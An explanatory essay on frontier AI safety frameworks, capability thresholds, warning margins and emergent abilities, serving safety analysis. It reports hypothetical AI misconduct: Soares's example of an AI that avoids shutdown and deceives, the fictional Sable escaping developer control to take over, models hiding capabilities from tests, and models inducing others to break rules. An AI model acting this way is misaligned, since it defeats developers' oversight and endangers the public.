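# Capability thresholds and warning signs when dangerous AI skills arrive separately or together

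## How capability thresholds work and what they assume about new skills

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill at which an AI developer has said in advance that its models will need stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Developers set out their thresholds in published safety frameworks, which also cover how they will test their models and respond to the results. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. By late 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea.

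These policies began as voluntary commitments, and lawmakers have since taken them up. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework covering the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

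A threshold is useful only if the test result comes early enough for someone to act on it. Whether it does depends partly on the developer and partly on whether dangerous skills arrive one at a time or several at once, and slowly or in a jump between tests.

### From a threat to a safeguard

To identify the threats that thresholds should cover, analysts either pick a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and work back to the tasks an attacker would have to complete, or start from what models can do and work forward to possible harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends combining the two. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reserves frameworks for risks where AI adds to what existing tools allow, a credible path leads to severe, large-scale harm, and the harm could be instantaneous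 or irreversible. METR found that the most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

Next the developer names a level of skill. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High for a model that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for one that could open up unprecedented ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

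Developers then run tests, which vary widely in cost. The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes the usual kinds. The cheapest take days and compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer has already cleared. Others look at a specific bottleneck, such as whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures, and take from a few days to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic tests, novices act out a large part of the threat, some with the model's help and some without. These tests are so expensive that a developer may not be able to run them for every model.

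Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is unusually explicit about what happens when a model nears a threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. Below each critical level, Google sets an "alert threshold" to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model hits the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually includes tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and measures against misuse, such as safety training and monitoring. If progress speeds up so much that the "safety buffer" looks inadequate, Google "may" test more often or move the alert threshold, but the framework doesn't require either.

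After putting safeguards in place, the developer still has to judge whether they are good enough for it to release the model or continue training it. The Frontier Model Forum treats this judgement as a second threshold.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models High. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the new standard. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. On September 1, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. So doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards, and putting them in place took more than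 eleven days. The framework had no level above Critical, and OpenAI was by then rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the company had imagined, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

METR breaks the companies' frameworks into nine elements, and six of the twelve companies have all nine. Every framework includes safeguards for release, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine name capability thresholds, nine set out when or how often the company will test, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability during tests, so that a low score does not merely reflect poor prompting. Early warning depends most on thresholds, test schedules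 and thorough testing, but these are among the elements some companies leave out.

### Why the thresholds measure skill

AI developers ultimately care about risk, but most do not set limits on it directly. Aviation regulators do this by specifying an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, drawing on plenty of data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why AI companies have mostly not followed. Any probability they gave for a disaster would be largely guesswork, because there is little history to go on, AI may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

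By contrast, anyone with the training records can measure computing power, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms now yield the same skill from less computing power, so a fixed limit misses dangerous small models and covers harmless large ones. The Forum would use computing power as a first filter at best.

Capability thresholds are a compromise. Testers can check whether a model gives clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen, and that skill leads fairly directly to harm, but the test leaves out who will use the model and under what conditions. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* partly fills that gap. It defines thresholds by how much a model would contribute to carrying out a particular threat scenario.

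The compromise makes the levels less precise. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that they are too vague to work as triggers. For example, reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's original framework. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, proposes that developers instead test for "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a model must have before it can have the dangerous one. These should be easier to define and should appear earlier. Pistillo also gives the main objection, that nobody understands capabilities well enough to draw up the list, and that an international standard takes about three years to develop while skills advance much faster. Component skills also give early warning only if some time passes between the last component and the dangerous skill itself.

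### Separate or joint, gradual or sudden

People often confuse two questions about how dangerous skills arrive. The first is whether several skills reach their thresholds at about the same time (joint arrival) or at clearly different times (separate arrival). The second is whether each skill grows gradually or suddenly. Growth is gradual if it is slow compared with the time between tests plus the time needed to put safeguards in place, and sudden if it is fast compared with that, so the answer depends on the developer as much as on the AI. For example, if a skill takes four months to go from harmless to dangerous and a company needs two months to install safeguards, the skill's growth is gradual if the company tests monthly but sudden if it tests twice a year.

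A warning sign is any observation, such as a test score or a minor incident, that indicates a dangerous skill is near. A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm and shows that much greater harm is possible. Developers design tests to produce warning signs. Warning shots are unplanned and harmful, but they may persuade people whom a test score would not. Harm can be abrupt even when the skill behind it grew slowly. The Frontier Model Forum says the risks covered by frameworks typically lack adequate warning signs before they fully materialise, which is a good reason to monitor the skill rather than wait for the harm.

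If skills arrive separately and gradually, thresholds work much as their designers hoped. Scores rise slowly over several models, so testers can anticipate the first skill, and the company learns from one set of safeguards before it needs another. Weak versions of a skill appear well before strong ones, so any warning shot is likely to be small and early.

When dangerous skills arrive suddenly but at different times, safeguards for the first come late, because a model can show no sign of the skill on one test and be well past the threshold on the next. But the surprise is a warning sign that the others may arrive suddenly too, so the company can test more often and widen its safety margins while they are still some way off. A warning shot can prompt the same precautions, provided people take it as a lesson about AI in general and not only about one skill, such as hacking.

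When dangerous skills arrive together and gradually, the problem is workload. Tests give warning of each skill, and because a rise in one is evidence about the others, even a general benchmark can serve as a warning sign. But the same security engineers and outside experts have to deal with several dangers within a few months. Skills can also combine. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, point out that several dangerous skills together may be worse than any of them alone at the same level, in which case a threshold that looks safe for one skill is too high. The ability to automate AI research is especially dangerous alongside other skills because it could shorten the time left to deal with them.

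When several dangerous skills arrive suddenly and together, testing mostly detects a change that has already happened. For example, a model might pass its assessment in March, and its successor might cross several thresholds at once in June. There may be no earlier warning, or the first incident may already be serious, because no weaker model existed to cause a smaller one. Releasing a model in a way the developer can quickly reverse also helps less in this case, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that this approach mainly suits risks that escalate continuously. Safety then depends mostly on what the developer put in place beforehand. One option the Forum mentions is to install safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible results and do the detailed testing alongside a limited release.

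### How much margin is enough

A simple inequality gives the condition for a warning to come in time. Let *m* be the safety margin, the distance between the level that triggers action and the level that is dangerous. Let *g* be the rate at which the skill grows, *T* the time between tests, and *R* the time needed to install safeguards. In the worst case a model passes the trigger level just after a test. The developer finds out only at the next test, *T* later, and then needs a further *R*. Meanwhile the skill grows by *g*(*T* + *R*), so warning comes in time only if

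*m* ≥ *g*(*T* + *R*)

Suppose the margin is 6 units, the skill grows by 1 unit a month, tests happen every 3 months, and safeguards take 2 months to prepare. The skill then grows by 1 × (3 + 2) = 5 units before the safeguards are ready, which is within the margin. At twice that growth rate, the skill gains 10 units, and the safeguards are ready two months too late. To stay within the margin at the faster rate, the company would have to cut the test interval plus the preparation time from five months to three, for instance by testing every month.

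If three dangerous skills pass their trigger levels together at the old pace, a team that handles them one after another finishes with the first after 2 months, the second after 4 and the third after 6. For the third, *R* is in effect 6, and 1 × (3 + 6) = 9, which is well over the margin. The second is also over the margin, at 1 × (3 + 4) = 7. No skill is growing faster than before, and reviewers who looked at each one separately would have judged the margin adequate.

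If a company stops training as soon as a test result triggers an alarm, growth during *R* drops to zero and the condition becomes *m* ≥ *gT*. Even the doubled pace then just meets the condition, since 2 × 3 = 6. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, after the Astra results and a security incident involving the company Hugging Face. It halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned run. One company's pause does not stop skills from growing elsewhere.

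The inequality also assumes that a test always catches a skill that is there. Bova and colleagues modelled what happens when tests miss things. They place all dangers on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity *r*(*u*) at each level *u*. For a model whose true level is *y*, the chance that the tests have detected nothing above some lower level *x* is

*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*

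If sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of having missed a threshold that the model has exceeded by *d* units is exp(−*kd*). Detection therefore becomes more likely only as the model moves further past the threshold. In their illustration, the scale has ten units, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. A sensitive set of tests detects the crossing half a step late on average. A set a quarter as sensitive detects it 1.5 steps late on average and has just under a 0.1 chance of missing it. If testers have also neglected dangers above level 6, that chance rises to 0.4.

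These lags can be compared only roughly with the earlier example, because the units in both are arbitrary. If a step is a month, the weaker tests add 1.5 months to the delay, which raises the growth the margin must cover from 5 to 6.5. A margin of 6 is then too small, though it is still enough with the sensitive tests, which raise the growth only to 5.5.

Bova and colleagues also consider the possibility that danger follows an S-shaped curve as general ability improves, growing slowly at first and then steeply. In that case, a developer who estimates *g* from early models will set the margin too small. They advise spreading tests between the level models seem to have reached and levels well above it. If tests keep lagging, they suggest that governments gain time by requiring developers to scale up in small steps. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers who raise capabilities in small,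 planned increments typically face fewer unexpected jumps.

### Thresholds at different heights on one scale

Skills that rise together along one scale can still become dangerous at different times, because some dangerous tasks are harder than others. Suppose three skills, A, B and C, track general ability exactly, and each rises from zero by one unit a month. If the levels that trigger action are 10 for A, 14 for B and 20 for C, the skills reach these thresholds in months 10, 14 and 20, even though they are perfectly correlated. With thresholds of 10, 10.5 and 11, all three would arrive within a month of each other.

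The table shows this with the same figures as before: a margin of 6 units above each trigger level, a test every three months (including one just before month 10), and a single team that needs two months per danger.

| Thresholds | Skill | Reaches threshold (month) | Test detects it | Safeguards ready | Skill is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 20 | A | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| | B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
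| | C | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 10, 10.5, 11 | A | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| | B | 10.5 | 13 | 17 | 16.5 |
| | C | 11 | 13 | 19 | 17 |

Every safeguard is ready at least a month early when the thresholds are spread out. When the thresholds are close together, the team is half a month late for B and two months late for C, even though the skills grow exactly as before.

Fast progress can also make skills arrive together, even when their thresholds lie well apart. At four units a month, a model starting from zero reaches thresholds at 10, 14 and 20 units after 2.5, 3.5 and 5 months, so it can cross all three between two quarterly tests. Unrelated skills can also reach their thresholds in the same month by coincidence. A strong correlation between skills is therefore not enough to predict whether they will arrive together. One would also need to know how many months apart the thresholds lie at the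 current pace. That is hard to estimate from the published frameworks, because most of them describe the levels for biology, hacking and AI research in words, with different terms for each.

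## The dispute over whether dangerous skills come as one package

Before most AI companies had a safety framework, AI safety researchers were arguing about how dangerous skills would arrive. Some expected that an AI good enough at general reasoning would become good at hacking, biology, persuasion and AI research at roughly the same time. Others expected weaker systems to show each skill first in a clumsier form, giving people time to react. Both sides mainly cared about whether humans will lose control of AI, but their answers depend on assumptions about whether the skills will arrive together and how suddenly. Those same factors determine whether capability thresholds can work.

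### The argument from general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work. Humans walked on the Moon even though natural selection never rewarded rocket engineering. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* similarly describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) when they evolved under no pressure to do either. If training finds this core, many skills should come with it, including some that nobody wanted. For example, Yudkowsky says nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

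Item 15 on the list is mostly about safety, though some readers take it as a claim that skills rise together. Yudkowsky expects that fast gains in ability will break many of the assumptions behind alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what its developers intend, at about the same time. Safeguards could therefore fail together even if dangerous skills arrived separately. For example, if a company relies on training its model to refuse harmful requests, one failure of that training could remove its protection against both hacking and biological weapons.

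Nate Soares (2022), a colleague of Yudkowsky, called the transition a "sharp left turn" in *A Central AI Alignment Problem*. He expects that some team's AI will one day generalise so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its greatest feats. He does not expect its alignment to generalise with it. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training keeps pulling a system towards general competence, while nothing pulls its goals towards the developers' goals with similar strength.

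Soares illustrates this with a fictional company whose AI lets certain video-game characters remove it from the game and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI tries to avoid shutdown and deceives people when useful. Soares adds that this could happen without the AI rewriting itself, since humans far outstrip chimpanzees even though they cannot redesign their own brains.

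The only historical evidence for this view is the case of humans, and how well it supports joint arrival depends on the timescale. Soares notes that humans far outperform other animals on airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, all because of the same general intelligence. Those gains came together on an evolutionary timescale, but people were moving heavy cargo by ship thousands of years before they could fly. So even if a core of general intelligence exists, the skills that depend on it could arrive far enough apart for a safety team to deal with them one by one.

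### Two optional claims and a bottleneck

Other alignment researchers have tried to make the sharp left turn concrete by breaking it into three main claims. The claims are that an AI's skills will generalise to many new fields, that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and that humans will not intervene successfully, because they either notice too late or cannot fix the problem in time. The first claim has two optional additions, which are that the skills arrive together (claim 1a) and that they arrive suddenly (claim 1b). Both make the danger greater, but it could also arise without them if an AI acquired its skills one field at a time over several years and people failed to respond.

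The same researchers describe how dangerous skills could arrive suddenly. An AI improves steadily at many skills but can't make much use of them until it gains one more, and then they all become useful at once. For example, a hacking agent might get better every month at finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them and moving through a network, but lose track of its plan after 20 minutes. It would fail every test that involves a complete attack, so its score would stay near zero. If its developer then gave it a better memory, the score would jump.

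Memory is one of the researchers' own candidates for the missing piece. Another is situational awareness, an AI's understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work, which would let it plan around them. A third is a new way of reasoning step by step, which might let a system do a week's thinking with the computing power previously needed for a day's.

This mechanism requires only a shared bottleneck, so it could operate even if intelligence has no simple core. How widely the bottleneck is shared determines whether skills arrive together. Better memory might help with hacking, persuasion and AI research, whereas better advice on handling cell cultures would help mainly with biology. The mechanism also suggests a way to get earlier warning. Besides testing component skills separately, as Pistillo proposes, testers can have a person supply the missing skill, such as keeping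 track of the plan, and see how far the model gets.

### Weaker systems first

Yudkowsky typically describes a catastrophe in which an AI can build nanotechnology and overpower everyone. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that other AI systems would come first, and would either kill people in more boring ways or transform research. He argued that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training selects against systems that hide what they can do. An AI able to develop nanotechnology should therefore follow one that did something slightly less impressive.

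Christiano thinks the same about AI that improves AI. He expects models to make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, spotting problems and proposing fixes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. On this view, there is no special level at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself".

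Most of this is an argument for gradual arrival, but Christiano is much closer to Yudkowsky on joint arrival. Christiano writes that an AI with a human-like mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and persuasion around the same time, and that either could come first. Christiano leans towards research coming first because developers train for it, many AIs can collaborate on it, and it is so unlike anything humans evolved to do that they should be easier to beat at it. This order would be useful, since people would get AI help with safety research before they had to worry about an AI talking them out of precautions.

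In the same essay, Christiano also grants that there may be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI, that a takeover could look like an abrupt coup, and that the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years or even months.

The two also disagree about how much anyone can learn from weak systems. Yudkowsky considers an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem, he argues, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can move on to the others. Deception also complicates capability tests, because a skill that a model has been hiding can seem to arrive suddenly even if it grew slowly.

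A sharp turn could be a warning sign if it came early enough. *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* compares timings and rates a turn near human level as the most dangerous. If the first turn happened in a weak model, researchers could watch its alignment fail and get some practice before the stakes were high.

### Whether human evolution is a guide to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on human evolution in their arguments, and in 2023 another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope, argued that they should not. According to Pope, humans surged ahead because culture let them pass on more of what they learned, whereas in most animals nearly all learning dies with the individual. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection takes one step per generation. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of that learning,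 knowledge built up roughly 100,000 times faster than genes changed.

AI developers have no similar untapped source of progress. Their models already learn from the human record, and they spend most of their computing power on large training runs instead of on millions of small ones whose results they throw away. Pope also attributes the breadth of human ability to science, which gradually widened what people could learn from. If AI works similarly, models should not suddenly become more general unless their training data also becomes broader, so developers could get some warning by monitoring that data. Pope still thinks fast progress is possible if AIs do AI research or gather their own data.

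Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, answers that Pope has explained only part of human progress. People pass ideas on, but they also pick out the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data. Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models in early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, because they did not select ideas in a way that permanently added to what they knew. An AI that could do so might go far beyond its training in any field, and counting its datasets would reveal little about how far it had advanced.

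Mathematics offers unusually good ways to check an answer. Byrnes describes AI systems that search for proofs and check them with a proof assistant such as Lean. Byrnes is more concerned with fields such as law, military strategy and running a business, where an AI would have to judge for itself whether an idea makes sense. Many skills could arrive together if judgement learned in mathematics carries over to those fields. Otherwise, the skills that are easy to check should come first.

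### Steady progress and sudden danger

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* renewed the dispute in 2025. The book includes a story about an AI, Sable, which learns to copy itself out of its developer's control, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research, and then uses these skills together to take over. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to the book's assumption of a sudden leap. He expects gradual progress, in which humans and each generation of AI work out how to align or control the next. Clara Collier argued in a review that if progress is slow and continuous, humanity will get more than one try. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that even the "slow" progress seen so far is fast enough to leave only one try, though with plenty of warning shots beforehand.

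Rob Bensinger (2025), in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's story does not assume a leap, since Sable's abilities stall at around human level. Bensinger also argues that a smooth rise in ability need not mean a smooth rise in power. For example, a ruler might feel safe from a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. But at some point the army becomes large enough to win, and the general's good behaviour before that point is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards.

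This argument is stronger on loyalty than on warning. The ruler can count the soldiers and could set a limit well below the number needed for a coup. A capability threshold does roughly the same for an AI's skills, and gradual growth makes the threshold easier to set correctly. But the ruler can't tell from the count what the general intends to do. Similarly, a company that sees a dangerous skill coming may still not know how to make the model safe once the model has that skill.

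In 2026, defenders of the book argued that the important question is whether an AI can outwit people, and that the answer can change quickly even while its intelligence rises slowly. They cite computer chess, where programs have gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later could expect to lose 90%.

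The example is less sudden than it sounds. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

*D* is about 382 for an expected score of 90% and about −382 for 10%, so the change from one to the other is roughly 760 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. A grandmaster who stayed at the same strength would expect to score 90% at the start, 68% after five years, 34% after ten and 11% after fifteen. To make the whole change in ten years, programs would have had to gain about 76 points a year.

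Annual checks would have shown the grandmaster's expected score falling by at most about 7 percentage points from one check to the next. If the same 50 rating points were gained every month instead, the whole change would take 15 months, and an annual check could miss most of it. Whether danger arrives suddenly therefore depends on the pace of improvement, not only on the shape of the chess curve.

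The defenders' example from software is closer to the timescales of safety frameworks. They describe Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, as somewhat useful for coding, and say Opus 4.5 revolutionised coding nine months later. A company that tested its models quarterly and needed two months to prepare safeguards, as in the earlier examples, could keep up with a change of that speed.

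### When one skill lags behind

The book's defenders also question whether separate arrival would help much. If AI research proves much harder to automate than persuasion, people would have longer to study persuasive AI, but the AI would also keep getting more persuasive. By the time it became good at research, it would be far more persuasive than if both skills had arrived early.

Suppose a takeover requires level 10 in both persuasion and research, and each skill grows by one level a month. If both start from zero together, they reach level 10 in month 10. If research starts a year later, the AI cannot take over until month 22, but by then its persuasion is at level 22. The delay leaves people better off only if their defences against persuasion improve by more than 12 levels in the extra year. The defenders are right that this is not guaranteed, but they give no reason to think defences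 will usually fall behind.

The order in which skills arrive also matters. Until models can do AI research, humans set the pace at which the other skills develop. If models gain that ability early, they can speed up the other skills and bring their arrival dates closer together. Some skills are also dangerous on their own. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if it is bad at everything else, so weak persuasion skills are no reason for a company to delay its biology safeguards.

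A company that considers a model safe because it lacks a skill also has to know which skill is missing. The defenders expect that some dangerous skills exist that nobody is tracking, and they note that models have become fairly good at getting other models to break their rules without being explicitly trained to. It is safer to test each known skill as though the model already had the others.

### What would change their minds

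Soares says two things could weaken the case for a sharp left turn. One is a technical understanding of intelligence, and the other is an AI reaching certain levels of ability without such a turn. Soares can't specify those levels in advance but hopes to recognise them. Good answers to moral questions from an AI would not count. Soares admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt the theory now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

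Christiano, by contrast, asks Yudkowsky for predictions that both can check. He has already lost one such test, a bet with Yudkowsky about AI progress in mathematics. In 2018, Christiano put the chance of a very fast takeoff at 30%, and according to Bensinger, he said in 2022 that losing the bet might raise that to 50%. The result is evidence about takeoff speed, but a bet on one field can't show whether skills arrive together.

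MacAskill's best guess is that, once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years' progress in one year, with a 10–20% chance of a much larger burst. A much faster year than that would count against the gradual view. But smooth progress before then would not settle the dispute. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could stay gradual and predictable until AIs learn to generate much better training data, and then jump.

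In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, one participant argued that an AI would have to be close to the best in many areas to take over the world, and that this is as unlikely as finding a human who is. Another replied that in general-purpose AI, improvements in those areas would be highly correlated. Comparing the scores of many models can show whether they are correlated.

There may also be warning signs before a sudden skill appears. On some tasks where models go abruptly from failing to succeeding, the probability they give to the right answer rises smoothly beforehand. Researchers who noticed this hoped to use such trends to predict whether a dangerous behaviour will arrive, though not when. Sceptics replied that the probabilities might rise just as smoothly on tasks where no jump follows, and asked what would count as the "right answer" for a skill such as concealing one's abilities.

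## Emergent abilities: skills that look sudden on one test and gradual on another

Much of the early evidence that AI skills can arrive suddenly came from the language models of 2020 to 2022. As developers made these models larger, their average error in predicting text fell smoothly. But on some tasks, scores stayed no better than guessing across several model sizes and then rose sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. The paper defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

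One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

In another example of a misleading test failure, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault, but Google's PaLM later managed the task with much the same design and about eight times the training compute.

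### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has *k* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of how the others went. The chance of getting the first two right is *p* × *p*, the chance of getting the first three right is *p* × *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting the whole task right is

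*P* = *p*^*k*

The average number of correct steps, *kp*, rises in a straight line as *p* increases, but the chance of getting every step right rises along a curve, as the figures for ten steps show.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance of getting all 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
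| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The slope of the curve is *kp*^(*k*−1), where *k* is the number of steps and *p* is the success rate on each step. In a ten-step task, raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the whole-task score when *p* is 50%, and about 3.9 points when *p* is 90%.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. The original tests were too short to detect such low success rates.

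They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One, exact string match, gives credit only for a perfect answer, so the derivation above applies. The other, multiple choice grade, gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the right one goes from no credit to full credit. LaMDA's jumps under this rule disappeared when the researchers scored its probabilities directly.

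Scoring does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found three tasks where the jump remained even under scores that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still saw jumps on two standard benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities, and dispute only the examples published so far.

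There is also evidence of real jumps during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces several abrupt gains to the moment a model learns a particular attention pattern, which determines the earlier words it draws on. Copying the pattern into an earlier version of the model made the skill appear sooner, as one would expect if a shared bottleneck holds skills back.

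### Where to set the alarm

The choice of score can decide whether a capability threshold gives any warning. Suppose a ten-step attack becomes unacceptably dangerous once a model completes it in 10% of attempts, which requires a success rate of about 79% on each step. If the step score rises by 5 points a month and the company, as in the earlier examples, tests every three months and needs two months to prepare safeguards, it needs a margin of 5 × (3 + 2) = 25 points. It should therefore start preparing them when the step score reaches 54%.

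A test of individual steps can easily measure a 54% success rate. But a model at that level completes the whole attack only about once in 440 attempts, so a test of the whole attack would probably record only failures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the standard rule of thumb that after *n* failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 128 failures, that is 2.3%, which corresponds to a 69% success rate on individual steps. The company could therefore have recorded no successes even though its model is about two months from being dangerous.

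An attacker usually needs every step to work, so the danger can still arrive quickly. In this example, the model's success rate on the whole attack rises from 0.2% to 10% in five months, then to 33% in the next two.

Averaging the steps can also mislead. If a model scores 95% on nine steps and 10% on the tenth, its average is 86.5%, but it completes the task only 6% of the time. If the weak step then improves to 95%, the success rate rises to 60%. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test of AI agents in the video game *League of Legends*, agents met 27% of the subgoals on tasks that involved staying alive and preserving resources, but never completed one. Across the whole test, they passed 25 of 36 checks on learning abilities and none of the 45 on killing an opponent. Testers should therefore report each step separately.

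Retries make matters worse. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time needs about 1,000 full runs, on average, to complete the task if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress and can retry the step it failed, it needs an average of only 20 attempts at individual steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what this means for safety tests. For *B* attempts at individual steps, when success is rare, the chance of completing the task is roughly

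- *Bp*^*k* if each failure erases all progress
- (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*! if the agent keeps all its progress

In one example, a model has failed ten tests of each step in a four-step task. If a failure erases its progress, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the model keeps its progress, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. The difference matters for hacking because evaluators test models on long chains of steps, and an intruder may keep access to a system after a later step fails.

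### Whether steps succeed independently

The derivation assumes that success on one step is independent of success on the next. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, and the resulting error can be large. If a model gets every step right in half of its tasks and every step wrong in the other half, its average step score is 50% and it completes half the tasks, but the derivation predicts that it would complete only 0.1% of them.

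*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's tests, in which models attempt the same software task several times. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if they were independent. This suggests that success depended more on the task than on luck, so a model that completes a dangerous task once may well be able to do it again.

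A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. The best model in their first experiment was almost perfect on the first step but had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, models made more mistakes of their own, though models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a run with one mistake has already failed, so further mistakes lower the average step score without lowering the whole-task score. A tester who estimated whole-task success by raising that average to the power of the number of steps would therefore underestimate the model's ability, and so the danger.

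If steps are independent and a model completes each one with probability *p*, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps in a row. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Testers should therefore track the per-step error rate on long tasks, because it falls tenfold in this example while per-step accuracy rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

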